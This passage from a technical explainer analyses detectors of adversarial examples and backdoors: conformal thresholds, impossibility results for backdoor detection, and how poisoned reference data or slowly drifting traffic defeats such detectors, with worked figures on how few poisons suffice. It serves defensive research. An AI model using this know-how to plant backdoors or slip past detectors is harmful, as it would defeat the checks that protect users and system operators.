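That minimum is not enough for a reliable threshold. The guarantee of 5% is an average over all the reference sets that builders might have happened to collect, and any one builder has only one of these. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* how much the true rate varies between such sets. If the score is continuous and the target rate is $\alpha$, the true false positive rate follows a Beta distribution:

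$$\mathrm{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

Its standard deviation, as a share of the target, is about $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n\alpha$ is the expected number of clean inputs above the threshold. The precision of the threshold therefore depends almost entirely on these few inputs.

If a detector's threshold is set on 100 clean reference inputs with a target false positive rate of 10%, there is about a 5% chance that the detector will actually reject more than 15% of clean inputs. With 1,600 inputs, the standard deviation of the true rate is 0.75 percentage points. But at a target of 1%, the same 1,600 inputs give a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of the target, and Bates and colleagues note that the true rate could quite possibly exceed 1.5%. Meng and Chen set the thresholds of their autoencoder detector on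 5,000 images with a false positive limit of 0.1%. Only about five images fall above such a threshold, so its true false positive rate has about a 13% chance of exceeding 0.15%.

Yun and colleagues measured this variation on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly drawing smaller reference sets and aiming for a 5% false positive rate each time. The rate varied by 2.00 percentage points with 100 images and 0.25 with 2,500. With all 5,000 reference images, the detector rejected 279 of 5,000 new clean images, or 5.58%, which is compatible with the target.

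A builder who wants more than a guarantee on the average false positive rate can aim for a lower rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the same Beta distribution to search for a threshold that keeps the false positive rate within a limit with a chosen probability. For example, a builder with 1,000 clean scores who wants to be 90% sure of staying below 5% should aim for about 4.1%. With this lower target, the detector will miss some attacks it would otherwise have caught.

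### Alarms when attacks are rare

If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 5% raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. About one in 527 alarms is a real attack.

This is why Xu, Evans and Qi, in *Feature Squeezing*, chose their threshold to limit the false positive rate to 5% instead of maximising accuracy. But when attacks are as rare as in this example, even 5% is far too high. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one clean input in 10,500.

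A conformal threshold at that level requires at least 10,500 clean inputs. Keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of the target would take about a million. Lowering the rate this far also requires a higher threshold, so the detector would probably catch fewer than 95% of the attacks.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also directly control the expected share of false alarms among the rejected inputs. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and rejects the first $k$ inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this expected share is at most $q$. But the procedure doesn't reduce the need for clean data. Rejecting about 190 of a million inputs with $q = 0.5$ requires p-values of at most 190 × 0.5/1,000,000 = 0.000095, which again takes about 10,500 reference inputs.

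Whether a detector is worth using depends on how common attacks are. The table shows the overall accuracy of the classifier and detector that Yun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 against fast gradient sign method attacks. A clean image counts as correct if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly. An attacked image counts as correct if the detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly. The first row is calculated from the accuracy they report for the classifier alone.

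| False positive rate | Accuracy if 0.1% of inputs are attacks | If 5% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.4% | 89.2% | 59.1% |
| 1% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 84.6% | 85.2% | 90.9% |

When one input in a thousand is an attack, the system is most accurate without the detector. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector improves accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. But accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a rejected holiday photograph and a misread stop sign lower it equally. A builder who considers a successful attack a thousand times worse than a false alarm would want the detector even when attacks are rare.

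### When the clean inputs change

Exchangeability can easily fail without an attacker. Cameras get dirty, users take up new habits, and companies launch in new countries. New clean inputs then come from a different distribution than the reference data, and the guarantee on the false positive rate no longer holds.

Yun and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to clean images and keeping only those that the classifier still labelled as before. Noise of up to 8/255 made little difference. At 32/255, a threshold set for a false positive rate of 5% rejected 17.5% of the images, and one set for 1% rejected 12.4%. In a separate test with five kinds of change, mild shifts in brightness and contrast had little effect, but the detector rejected too many heavily pixelated or noisy images. Resetting the threshold on clean images with the same change brought the false positive rate back to between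 4.5% and 5.4% for all five. A detector's builders therefore need new clean data whenever conditions change or they replace the classifier.

The score may still separate attacks from clean inputs after such a change. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for language models whose score, an acceptance rate, falls when a prompt contains a trigger. The average score for clean prompts ranged from about 0.68 for summarising news articles to 0.83 for mathematical problems. A threshold of 0.70 might suit the mathematical problems, but it would reject a typical summary request. Prompts with a trigger scored far lower on average than clean prompts of any kind. Even on the summaries, the hardest case, the AUROC was 0.874.

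Efforts to keep the reference data clean can also cause a shift, because stricter vetting may make the data less like the inputs the detector will receive. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) discusses a detector of adversarial prompts whose builders select the reference prompts by who wrote them. If the builders take prompts only from trusted users, for instance, they can be fairly confident that the prompts are harmless, but trusted users may ask for different things than the public does.

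If the builders know how the two groups differ, they can correct for it. Let $w(x)$ be the ratio of the probability of $x$ in ordinary traffic to its probability in the reference data. The weighted p-value is

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s(x_i)\ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 reference prompts are about programming and 20 are casual conversation, while ordinary traffic is split evenly between the two. Each programming prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each casual prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A new casual prompt arrives, and one programming prompt and three casual prompts in the reference data score at least as high. The unweighted p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05, so the detector would reject the prompt. The weighted p-value is 10.625/102.5, or about 0.10, so the prompt passes. The correction works only if the builders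 know the weights, and it can't help with kinds of input that are missing from the reference data.

Testing inputs in batches doesn't avoid the problem. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian et al., 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a clean reference set and tests whether both come from the same distribution. To set the threshold, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and records how much the halves differ by chance. Larger batches provide more evidence. An older statistic, which mainly compares averages, detected 59% of batches of 20 adversarial examples and 91% of batches of 100. *USAD*'s own statistics also compare the spread of the feature vectors and their response to noise, and can detect attacks in batches of only ten. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the test detects any difference in the properties it measures, so a harmless change in the inputs can also set it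 off.

The opposite failure is also possible, where the inputs change drastically but the distribution of p-values stays the same. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that this can happen even when the score is based on full knowledge of the original distribution and makes the best possible predictions. Suppose clean inputs are points in a plane, scattered around the origin in a symmetric bell shape, and the score is the distance from the origin. An attacker sends points that all lie on a single line extending right from the origin, with the same distribution of distances as before. The change would be obvious in a plot, but every p-value is as likely as it was, so a detector with a false positive rate of 5% catches only 5% of the attacks.

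### Perfect knowledge of clean data is not enough

A better score would catch the points on the line. The attacker could respond by choosing a different pattern, which raises the question of whether any score could catch every attack. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) answer it for backdoors in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. The detector must decide whether someone has replaced some of the $N$ samples in a training set with backdoored ones. They define four types of detector:

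| Type | What the detector can use |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some extra clean samples |
| 1 | The training set and some extra clean samples |
| 2 | The training set and the exact distribution of clean samples |
| 3 | The training set and the exact distributions of clean and backdoored samples |

A Type 3 detector can apply the likelihood-ratio test, and no other test does better. Someone who downloads a finished model and wants to check it is a Type 0 detector. A Type 2 detector can do anything that Types 0 and 1 can, because it can draw as many clean samples as it likes and train the model itself. So if Type 2 fails, Types 0 and 1 will fail too, even if they collect more clean samples.

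Pichler and colleagues prove in their main theorem that Type 2 fails in the worst case. They measure the error $\alpha$ as the average of the false positive rate and the share of missed backdoors, so a coin toss has an error of 0.5. The alphabet is the set of all values that a sample can take, and its size is $|\mathcal{X}|$. They also require the backdoored samples to differ greatly from the clean ones, with a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it is 1 if they don't overlap. Even so, if the alphabet is infinite, for every Type 2 detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor against which it does no better than a coin toss.

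For a finite alphabet, an error of $\alpha$ in every case is possible only if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $\ln 2\alpha$ is −1.609. If a sample can take a million values, $\beta|\mathcal{X}| - 1$ is 99,999, and the bound is

$$N \ge -0.80 + \sqrt{0.65 + 99{,}999 \times 1.609} \approx 400.$$

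A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels can take $2^{784}$ values, or about $10^{236}$. For such images, the same formula requires about $4 \times 10^{117}$ training samples, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The formula doesn't include the number of extra clean samples.

The bound is only a minimum, and 400 samples may be far too few even for the small alphabet. Pichler and colleagues also prove that a suitable detector exists once the training set is large enough. If the attacker replaces 10% of the samples and the alphabet has a million values, the theorem guarantees this only with about $10^{15}$ samples. The true requirement lies somewhere between the minimum and this number.

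### Why repeats are the only clue

The proof uses a clean distribution in which every value is equally likely. The attacker picks a tenth of the values at random and draws the backdoored samples only from those. This distribution is very different from the clean one, but the detector doesn't know which values the attacker picked. So to the detector, any single backdoored sample is equally likely to be any value, just like a clean sample.

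Only repeated values can reveal the attack, since they are more common when samples come from a tenth of the alphabet than from all of it. As in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, the number of samples needed for a repeat grows with the square root of the number of possible values. With 400 samples from 100,000 values, the chance of at least one repeat is about 55%. With images, two samples will practically never be identical.

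Pichler and colleagues extend the result to detectors that judge a single input to a model that may have a backdoor. Let $r$ be the smaller of the probability that the model and the input are both clean and the probability that the model has a backdoor and the input contains the trigger. With an infinite alphabet, even a detector that knows the exact clean distribution and has the training set can't guarantee an error below $r$. If the two cases are equally likely and nothing else can happen, $r$ is 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. If triggered inputs make up 1% of the total and clean inputs to clean models are more common, $r$ is 0.01, which a detector can match by accepting every input.

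The same construction applies to a detector that screens inputs one at a time for adversarial examples. Averaged over the attacker's random choices, attack inputs have the same distribution as clean inputs, so the detector rejects both at the same rate. For at least one of those choices, then, its detection rate is no higher than its false positive rate. However much clean data the builders have, they cannot guarantee a detection rate above the false positive rate unless they also assume something about the attack.

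### Assumptions that make detection possible

Real attackers face restrictions that this proof leaves out. The theorem only requires backdoored samples to follow a different distribution from clean ones. They don't have to change how the model behaves. In the proof, every backdoored sample could also be a clean sample with the same label, and training on such samples wouldn't obviously plant a backdoor. The clean distribution is also artificial. If every black-and-white image is equally likely, nearly all of them look like static. A builder whose clean data consists of handwritten digits, however, can notice a yellow square in the corner.

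Pichler and colleagues give one example in which the backdoor evades detection. The data are points in a plane, in two classes, and the detector projects them onto a line and checks whether the projections have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line flips the labels of some points and moves them so that the distribution of the projections stays the same. With half of 150 samples backdoored, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, although the backdoor had moved the boundary between the classes. This example is much closer than the theorem to what an attacker would do, but it is much weaker evidence because the attack defeats only detectors that use one fixed projection.

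Pichler and colleagues call the search for universal backdoor detectors "an exercise in futility", but they accept that detectors can work in specific scenarios. Someone building a detector may assume, for example, that the trigger is a small patch, or that all triggered inputs share the same one. The paper shows that clean data becomes valuable again when the possible attacks are limited enough that a detector can learn to recognise unusual data from clean samples alone. With enough clean samples, a Type 1 detector can then get arbitrarily close to the error of a Type 3 detector, which is built with exact knowledge of the attack.

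Designers have to state such assumptions and test them, including on models and inputs that nobody has attacked. Almost all the backdoor defences that Pichler and colleagues examined had been evaluated only on backdoored models, so their designers couldn't say how often the defences would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

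## What happens when the reference data is poisoned?

If an attacker supplies some of the examples that teach a detector what clean inputs look like, the detector may learn to treat attacks as normal. The damage depends on how the detector uses its reference data and on the contamination rate, which is the fraction of that data the attacker has manipulated. A few manipulated images can disable some detectors, while others still work when a large minority of their reference data is poisoned.

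### Poisoned descriptions and poisoned thresholds

Let $\gamma$ be the contamination rate, and let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of clean inputs and attacks, as before. A detector that estimates density from the contaminated data learns the mixture

$$p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(x) + \gamma\,p_1(x) \;\ge\; \gamma\,p_1(x).$$

However rare $x$ is among clean inputs, its estimated density can't fall below $\gamma p_1(x)$. Suppose one kind of picture makes up one in a million clean inputs but 20% of attacks. With 1% contamination, it makes up about 0.2% of the reference data, so it looks 2,000 times as common as it is among clean inputs.

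To corrupt the description of normal inputs in this way, the poisons have to resemble the later attack. To corrupt the threshold, they only need high scores. Take a conformal detector with 999 reference inputs and a target false positive rate of 5%. If 50 of them are poisons that score at least as high as the attack, the attack's p-value is at least

$$\frac{1+50}{999+1} = 0.051,$$

and the detector never rejects it. The attacker therefore needs a share of the reference data about equal to the target false positive rate. For a target of 1%, ten poisons among 999 inputs are enough. For a target of 0.01% with 9,999 reference inputs, one is enough, because it raises the lowest possible p-value from 0.0001 to 0.0002. So the builders who most need to avoid false alarms, because attacks on their system are rare, are also the most exposed.

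False alarms nearly disappear along with the detections. With 49 such poisons and 950 clean inputs, the detector rejects a new clean input only if it scores higher than all 950, which happens about once in 951 times instead of once in 20. Unusually few false alarms are therefore a warning sign, though operators could easily mistake them for a sign of a good detector. The AUROC stays the same even as the detection rate falls to zero, because the poisons move the threshold without changing the scores of test inputs.

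Attackers have a harder time causing more false alarms. If they add 100 low-scoring inputs to 899 clean ones, the false positive rate rises only from 5% to 5.6%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to particle physics, describes contamination by high-scoring data as fail-safe because it reduces detections but causes no extra false discoveries. A physicist may well prefer missing a new particle to announcing one that doesn't exist, but missed detections are the main concern for someone guarding against attacks. The paper also warns that the false positive rate can exceed its target if the contamination is adversarial or affects the training of the score.

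Accidental contamination does less harm than worst-case poisoning. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* measured the loss with CIFAR-10 photographs as clean data and images from six other datasets as outliers. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught on average 17% more outliers with a clean reference set than with one that was 1% contaminated. The gap grew to 55% at 3% contamination and 96% at 5%. An attacker who chose the highest-scoring poisons would need only about 1% contamination to stop detection altogether.

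Poisoning the reference data does little harm to a detector that hardly works with clean data. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tests a detector for false statements made by language models and finds a median AUROC of 0.653 both with clean reference data and when half of it comes from false statements. The paper attributes this to the heavy overlap between the two distributions, which also keeps the AUROC low.

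### How much contamination each score tolerates

Many detectors measure distance from a mean in units of the usual variation. Suppose that a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 among clean inputs, that attack inputs all have the value 6, and that the detector rejects anything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean. With contamination rate $\gamma$, the mean moves to $6\gamma$ and the variance becomes $(1-\gamma)(1+36\gamma)$. The attack's score is then

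$$z = \frac{6 - 6\gamma}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)(1+36\gamma)}} = \sqrt{\frac{36(1-\gamma)}{1+36\gamma}}.$$

With clean reference data, the score is 6. At 5% contamination it drops to 3.5, and the detector still catches the attack. The attack starts to pass at 7.5% contamination, and at 10% the score is 2.7.

Most of this comes from the increase in variance. At 10% contamination the mean has moved only to 0.6, but the standard deviation has doubled. If the builders had fixed the limit at a distance of 3 instead of estimating the standard deviation, the attack would pass only once half the data was poisoned.

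Moving the attack farther away doesn't help the detector much, because distant poisons inflate the variance more. For an attack at distance $d$, the squared score is $d^2(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma d^2)$, which is always below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. At 10% contamination this limit is 9, so an attack at any distance scores below 3.

The same formula holds for the Mahalanobis distance if all the poisons and the attack share one feature vector, with $d$ as the attack's distance under clean data. The limit is much more serious in high dimensions. If clean feature vectors have 2,048 entries and follow a normal distribution, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is a squared distance of about 2,150. Every such attack would stay below that threshold if poisons made up more than about one in 2,150 reference images, or 0.05%. Lee and colleagues compute a single covariance matrix for all classes, so on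 CIFAR-10 this would take about two dozen of the 50,000 training images. Real feature vectors aren't normally distributed, and poisoning helps an attack less if its feature vector is some distance from the poisons. But the poison frogs attack shows that an attacker can place an image's feature vector very close to a chosen one.

Scores based on nearest neighbours can fail even sooner. Suppose the score is the distance to the tenth-nearest of 1,000 reference points. Ten poisoned points, just 1% of the data, reduce the score to almost zero if they are placed where the attack will land. Collecting more clean data doesn't help, because ten poisoned points are still enough among 100,000.

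Local intrinsic dimensionality depends on the ratios between neighbour distances, so one close poison has a large effect. If an input's 20 nearest neighbours lie at distances between 9 and 10, with an average log ratio of −0.05, the estimated dimension is 20. If a poison at distance 0.1 replaces one of those neighbours, its log ratio is about −4.6, which alone brings the estimate below 4.4. The detector would treat this low value as a sign that the input is clean. Ma and colleagues compare each input with a random batch of 100 images, and at 1% contamination, 63% of such batches contain at least one poison.

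### Poisons concentrated in one class

Kernel density and similar detectors compare an input only with reference data from the predicted class. An attacker who knows which class the adversarial example will imitate can give all the poisoned reference examples that label.

Suppose that poisons make up a share $p$ of a ten-class dataset and all carry one label, while the clean images are spread evenly over the ten classes. The target class then contains a share $(1-p)/10$ of clean images and $p$ of poisons, so its contamination rate is

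$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/10 + p} = \frac{10p}{1+9p}.$$

For $p$ = 1%, 9% of the target class is poisoned, and for $p$ = 10%, 53% is. With 1,000 classes, as in the usual version of ImageNet, poisoning 0.1% of the images is enough to make up half of the target class.

The table applies this to the invented examples above. It assumes that each class has its own reference data and that the attacker targets one of ten classes.

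| Detector | Poisons needed in the class | Poisons needed in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbours, 1,000 images per class | 1% | 0.1% |
| Conformal threshold with a 5% target | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Mean with a fixed distance limit | 50% | 9.1% |

With poisoned data, comparing an input only with its predicted class multiplies the attacker's effort by up to ten.

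### Experiments with contaminated base sets

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested five poisoning defences that require a base set of clean examples, first with a clean base set and then with a few poisoned examples mixed in. The frequency detector is designed to detect poisoned images, and MNTD to detect models that contain a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are designed to remove a backdoor from a model, and MW-Net to train an accurate model despite wrong labels.

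| Defence | Measure | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Poisons in the base set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 | 50% |
| MNTD | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 | 97.4% |
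| MW-Net | Accuracy on clean test images | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 | 69.99% |

One poisoned image in 100 made the frequency detector worse than guessing. The threshold arithmetic would predict a smaller effect, since a single high-scoring image among 100 reference inputs can't defeat a 5% test. The damage more likely occurs when the detector learns from the reference set, where even one poisoned example may lead it to treat the trigger as normal.

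Zeng and colleagues explain the difference between I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, two methods for removing backdoors. Both paste a trigger into some of the base images and retrain the model on them to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. I-BAU pastes the trigger into fewer images, so a few real poisons in the base set can more easily outweigh them.

The experiment's results were mixed. Neural Cleanse was tested with a base set that was 3% poisoned, and MW-Net with one that was 20% poisoned, yet MW-Net still did much better than no defence. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore overstate the results when they summarise them as a collapse of all five defences once less than 1% of the base set is poisoned. They also argue that base sets of the usual size, from 100 images upwards, are likely to contain poisons, but the likelihood depends on how the builders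 pick the images and how much of the source is poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 images almost certainly includes a poison if 1% of the source is poisoned, but the chance is only about 10% if the rate is 0.01%.

None of the five defences is a detector of adversarial examples. Tests that contaminate only the reference data of such a detector are hard to find. The closest ones concern out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) let an attacker alter a tenth of the training images of street scenes. The detector's AUROC was then 0.841 on ordinary inputs and 0.023 on inputs with the attacker's triggers. But the altered images had also changed the classifier whose confidence served as the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contaminated reference data.

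The argument that poisoning can compromise adversarial-example detectors therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic, which is solid for a threshold or a nearest-neighbour distance. It is less certain for scores that combine many layers of a network, because the attacker would have to place the poisoned examples well in all the layers that matter.

### Poisons that pass outlier filters

Builders who suspect poisoning may filter the data before using it. An outlier filter scores every example by how unusual it is and discards the highest-scoring ones, perhaps 5% of each class. The filter is therefore a detector that uses the contaminated dataset as its reference data.

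Filters work well against attackers who don't try to evade them. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, found that the poisoned examples from attacks then considered optimal looked quite different from genuine data. Those attacks maximised damage to the model without limiting how odd the examples could look.

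Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added such a limit. They considered five filters:

- distance from the class mean;
- distance from the class mean along the line joining the two class means;
- the loss of a model trained on all the data;
- distance from the main directions of variation in the data;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

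None of the older attacks tested got past these filters, but three new ones did. Adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails, and that of a similar classifier from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

The attacks evade the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisons close together. A lone point far from the rest of the data has distant neighbours, but poisons in a tight cluster have close ones, so the filter accepts them all. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering does not weaken the attack for the two-class linear models they studied, because copies of only two distinct points can do as much damage as any more varied set of poisons.

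A filter based on class means is harder to fool this way, because 3% of the data can't move a mean very far. Here the attacker solves an optimisation problem to find the poisons that raise the model's test error most while still passing the filters. To make this manageable, two of the attacks start from "decoy" parameters, a bad model that still fits its training data well, then look for poisons that would make training produce that model. Because the poisons fit the bad model, the builders can't find them by discarding examples with a high loss.

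Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. They attacked linear classifiers, not deep networks, and aimed to lower overall accuracy. Their results show that passing an outlier filter is weak evidence that data is clean, but because of this setup, they don't show how easily a realistic attacker could hide poisoned images in a detector's reference collection.

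### Detectors that keep learning

Anomaly detectors were an early subject of research on poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* remarks that earlier studies of such attacks covered only simple anomaly detectors. Many of these detectors monitored computer networks, where operators have to retrain them regularly because normal traffic changes, so an attacker can poison them just by sending traffic.

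*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector for Abilene, an American research network. The detector finds the four main patterns of variation in a week of traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic doesn't fit them. Like the autoencoder detectors, it scores an input by its reconstruction error. An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network adds irregular extra traffic along that route during the training week. The detector then treats large swings there as one of the main patterns.

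On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. When the attacker increased traffic on the route by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%. A slower version of the attack, called Boiling Frog, increased the added traffic over several weeks. After three weeks of 5% growth per week, the detector had a 50% chance of missing the flood.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can move a detector that accepts everything within a radius $r$ of the mean of its data. The detector has to accept each poison, so the attacker's best choice is a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack. If the detector keeps a window of $n$ points and gives each new point a weight of $1/n$, each such poison moves the mean by $r/n$.

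An attacker needs 4,000 poisoned points to move the centre by four radii when the detector uses a window of 1,000 points. A detector that keeps all its past data is much harder to shift, because each poisoned point moves the centre less than the one before. Starting from 1,000 clean points, the same shift takes about 53,600 poisoned points. But keeping all the data stops the detector from adapting to legitimate changes.

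These numbers apply when the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack. If the attacker controls only a share $\nu$, clean traffic pulls the centre back, and the two effects balance once the centre has moved $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, assuming that the detector accepts all clean inputs. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move it only 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts, and needs 80% to move it four radii. Kloft and Laskov found their bounds tight on real web traffic and attacks. Their result is the best reason for optimism here, but it depends on a radius that the attacker can't enlarge.

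A detector can also contaminate its own reference data. In the preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, independent researcher Balachandran (2026) studies detectors that collect examples from their unlabeled inputs. Some keep a collection of abnormal examples. When only clean inputs arrive for a while, such a detector still adds the most unusual of them to it. Similar clean inputs then look more suspicious, and the detector adds those too.

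Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong entries in the collection, and suppose that the next entry is wrong with probability $a + b\rho$. If $b$ is below 1, the share settles at

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

With $a = 0.02$ (an invented value), it settles at 4% if $b$ is 0.5 but at 40% if $b$ is 0.95. Balachandran measured slopes of about 0.95. In tests where abnormal inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the collection was clean, and the AUROC averaged 0.163 lower than the same detector's without updates.

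Detectors that collect normal examples are more like those in earlier sections. They lost only 0.026, but no attacker was choosing the inputs. Balachandran's remedy is to admit new examples only after comparing them with a fixed reference set. This kept the share of wrong entries below about 11%, but a fixed set goes out of date. At a target false positive rate of 10%, detectors calibrated once on their training data rejected 19.4% of clean inputs. Recalibrating on recent inputs lets contamination back in, and Balachandran proves that it isn't always possible to tell contamination from a harmless change using unlabelled data.

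### Medians and trimmed estimates

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data can't move far, can prevent much of this damage. Unlike the mean, which is sensitive to every value, the median depends only on the middle of the data. The corresponding measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the data from their median. For normally distributed data, multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation.

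In the earlier example with attacks at 6, 10% contamination moves the median from 0 to 0.14 and the estimated standard deviation from 1 to 1.14. The attack scores 5.1 and the detector rejects it easily, whereas with the mean and the ordinary standard deviation it scored 2.7 and passed. The robust version fails only when contamination reaches about 30%, four times the rate at which the ordinary version fails.

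Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, applied this idea to the network detector. They identified the main patterns using a measure based on the median absolute deviation instead of variance, and chose a threshold suited to the larger errors that occur in real traffic. Poisoning distorted the original detector badly but had little effect on the new one, even when the attacker added the poison gradually. On clean traffic the two performed about equally well. This is good evidence that builders can reduce the harm from contamination with little loss of performance on clean data, at least when there are only a few dozen measurements per time step, though feature vectors with thousands of entries are a harder case.

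Robust estimates need most of the data to be clean, and concentrating the poisons in one class can remove that clean majority within the class. If all the poisons target one of ten classes, poisons totaling 4% of the whole dataset are enough to make up 30% of that class, the level at which the median-based detector fails. At 10% of the dataset, they make up most of the class, so a robust estimate would describe the poisons and treat the clean images as outliers.

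Thresholds are harder to protect than averages, because the middle of the data is a poor guide to where the most extreme 1% of clean scores begins, and the poisons lie in that region. Discarding the highest scores before setting the threshold can remove poisons, but it also removes some unusual clean inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs by removing as many of the highest scores as there were outliers. At a target of 1%, the trimmed detector's false positive rate was 1.7% with 1% contamination, 2.7% with 3% and 3.6% with 5%. The test used the exact contamination rate, which a real builder would have to guess.

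## Can these detectors catch attacks planted during training?

An attacker who poisons the training data changes the network itself and may not need to alter the test input. Poisoned reference data is therefore only one way that poisoning can get past a detector. Whether detectors are weaker against poisoning than against test-time attacks depends on the kind of poisoning. They mostly aren't weaker against backdoors with a simple trigger when the reference data is clean.

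### Four detectors tried on backdoors

Someone has to put a backdoor's trigger into the test input, so the detector has something to find. Jin and colleagues took four detectors of adversarial examples, adapted them and ran them on both kinds of attack. The adversarial examples came from the Carlini–Wagner attack. The backdoors came from the method of Gu and colleagues, with these triggers:

- a white square of 4 × 4 pixels near the corner of handwritten digits;
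- a white square of 5 × 5 pixels on traffic signs;
- a square on photographs of 83 celebrities;
- a watermark spread across the same photographs.

All four triggers worked nearly every time and hardly affected accuracy on clean images.

Earlier sections describe three of the detectors: model mutation, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality. The fourth uses a nearest-neighbour classifier at each layer of the network to predict the input's class from that layer's activations. For clean inputs, the predictions settle on the final answer and seldom change in the deeper layers, whereas for attack inputs the early layers still reflect the true class and the prediction switches late.

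The detector scores each new input using $p_i$, the share of clean inputs whose guess switches at layer $i$. It adds $\ln p_i$ for every layer where the new input's guess switches and $\ln(1-p_i)$ for every layer where it doesn't, and rejects inputs with a low total. In an invented example, clean inputs switch at three successive layers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.02. An input that switches only at the first layer scores −1.3, while one that switches only at the last scores −4.4 because clean inputs rarely switch that late.

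The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | Attack | Digits, square | Traffic signs, square | Faces, square | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | Adversarial | 0.9759 | 0.9391 | 0.9247 | 0.8491 |
| | Backdoor | 0.9266 | 0.8181 | 0.9654 | 0.8081 |
| Switching between layers | Adversarial | 0.9989 | 0.8497 | 0.9454 | 0.9450 |
| | Backdoor | 0.9989 | 0.9628 | 0.9492 | 0.9572 |
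| Kernel density | Adversarial | 0.8549 | 0.7952 | 0.8075 | 0.7795 |
| | Backdoor | 0.9999 | 0.9925 | 0.9964 | 0.7085 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Adversarial | 0.9253 | 0.9074 | 0.8290 | 0.8510 |
| | Backdoor | 0.9670 | 0.9925 | 0.8765 | 0.7588 |

The detectors did better on backdoors than on adversarial examples in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five, and the same in one. Kernel density improved the most. Its score on digits rose from 0.8549 to 0.9999, and it was nearly perfect on every square trigger. On the watermark, however, three of the four detectors did worse than on adversarial examples, and kernel density fell to 0.7085. Jin and colleagues say in their abstract that the detectors are more accurate on backdoors than on adversarial examples, but this is truer of the squares than of the watermark.

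The study tests the detectors under favourable conditions. It assumes that the defender can read the network's inner layers and has clean reference data ("sufficient benign samples"). The triggers are about as simple as possible. No attacker tried to evade the detectors with either the triggers or the adversarial examples, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it covers only attackers who are unaware of the detectors.

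### Far from the boundary and far from clean data

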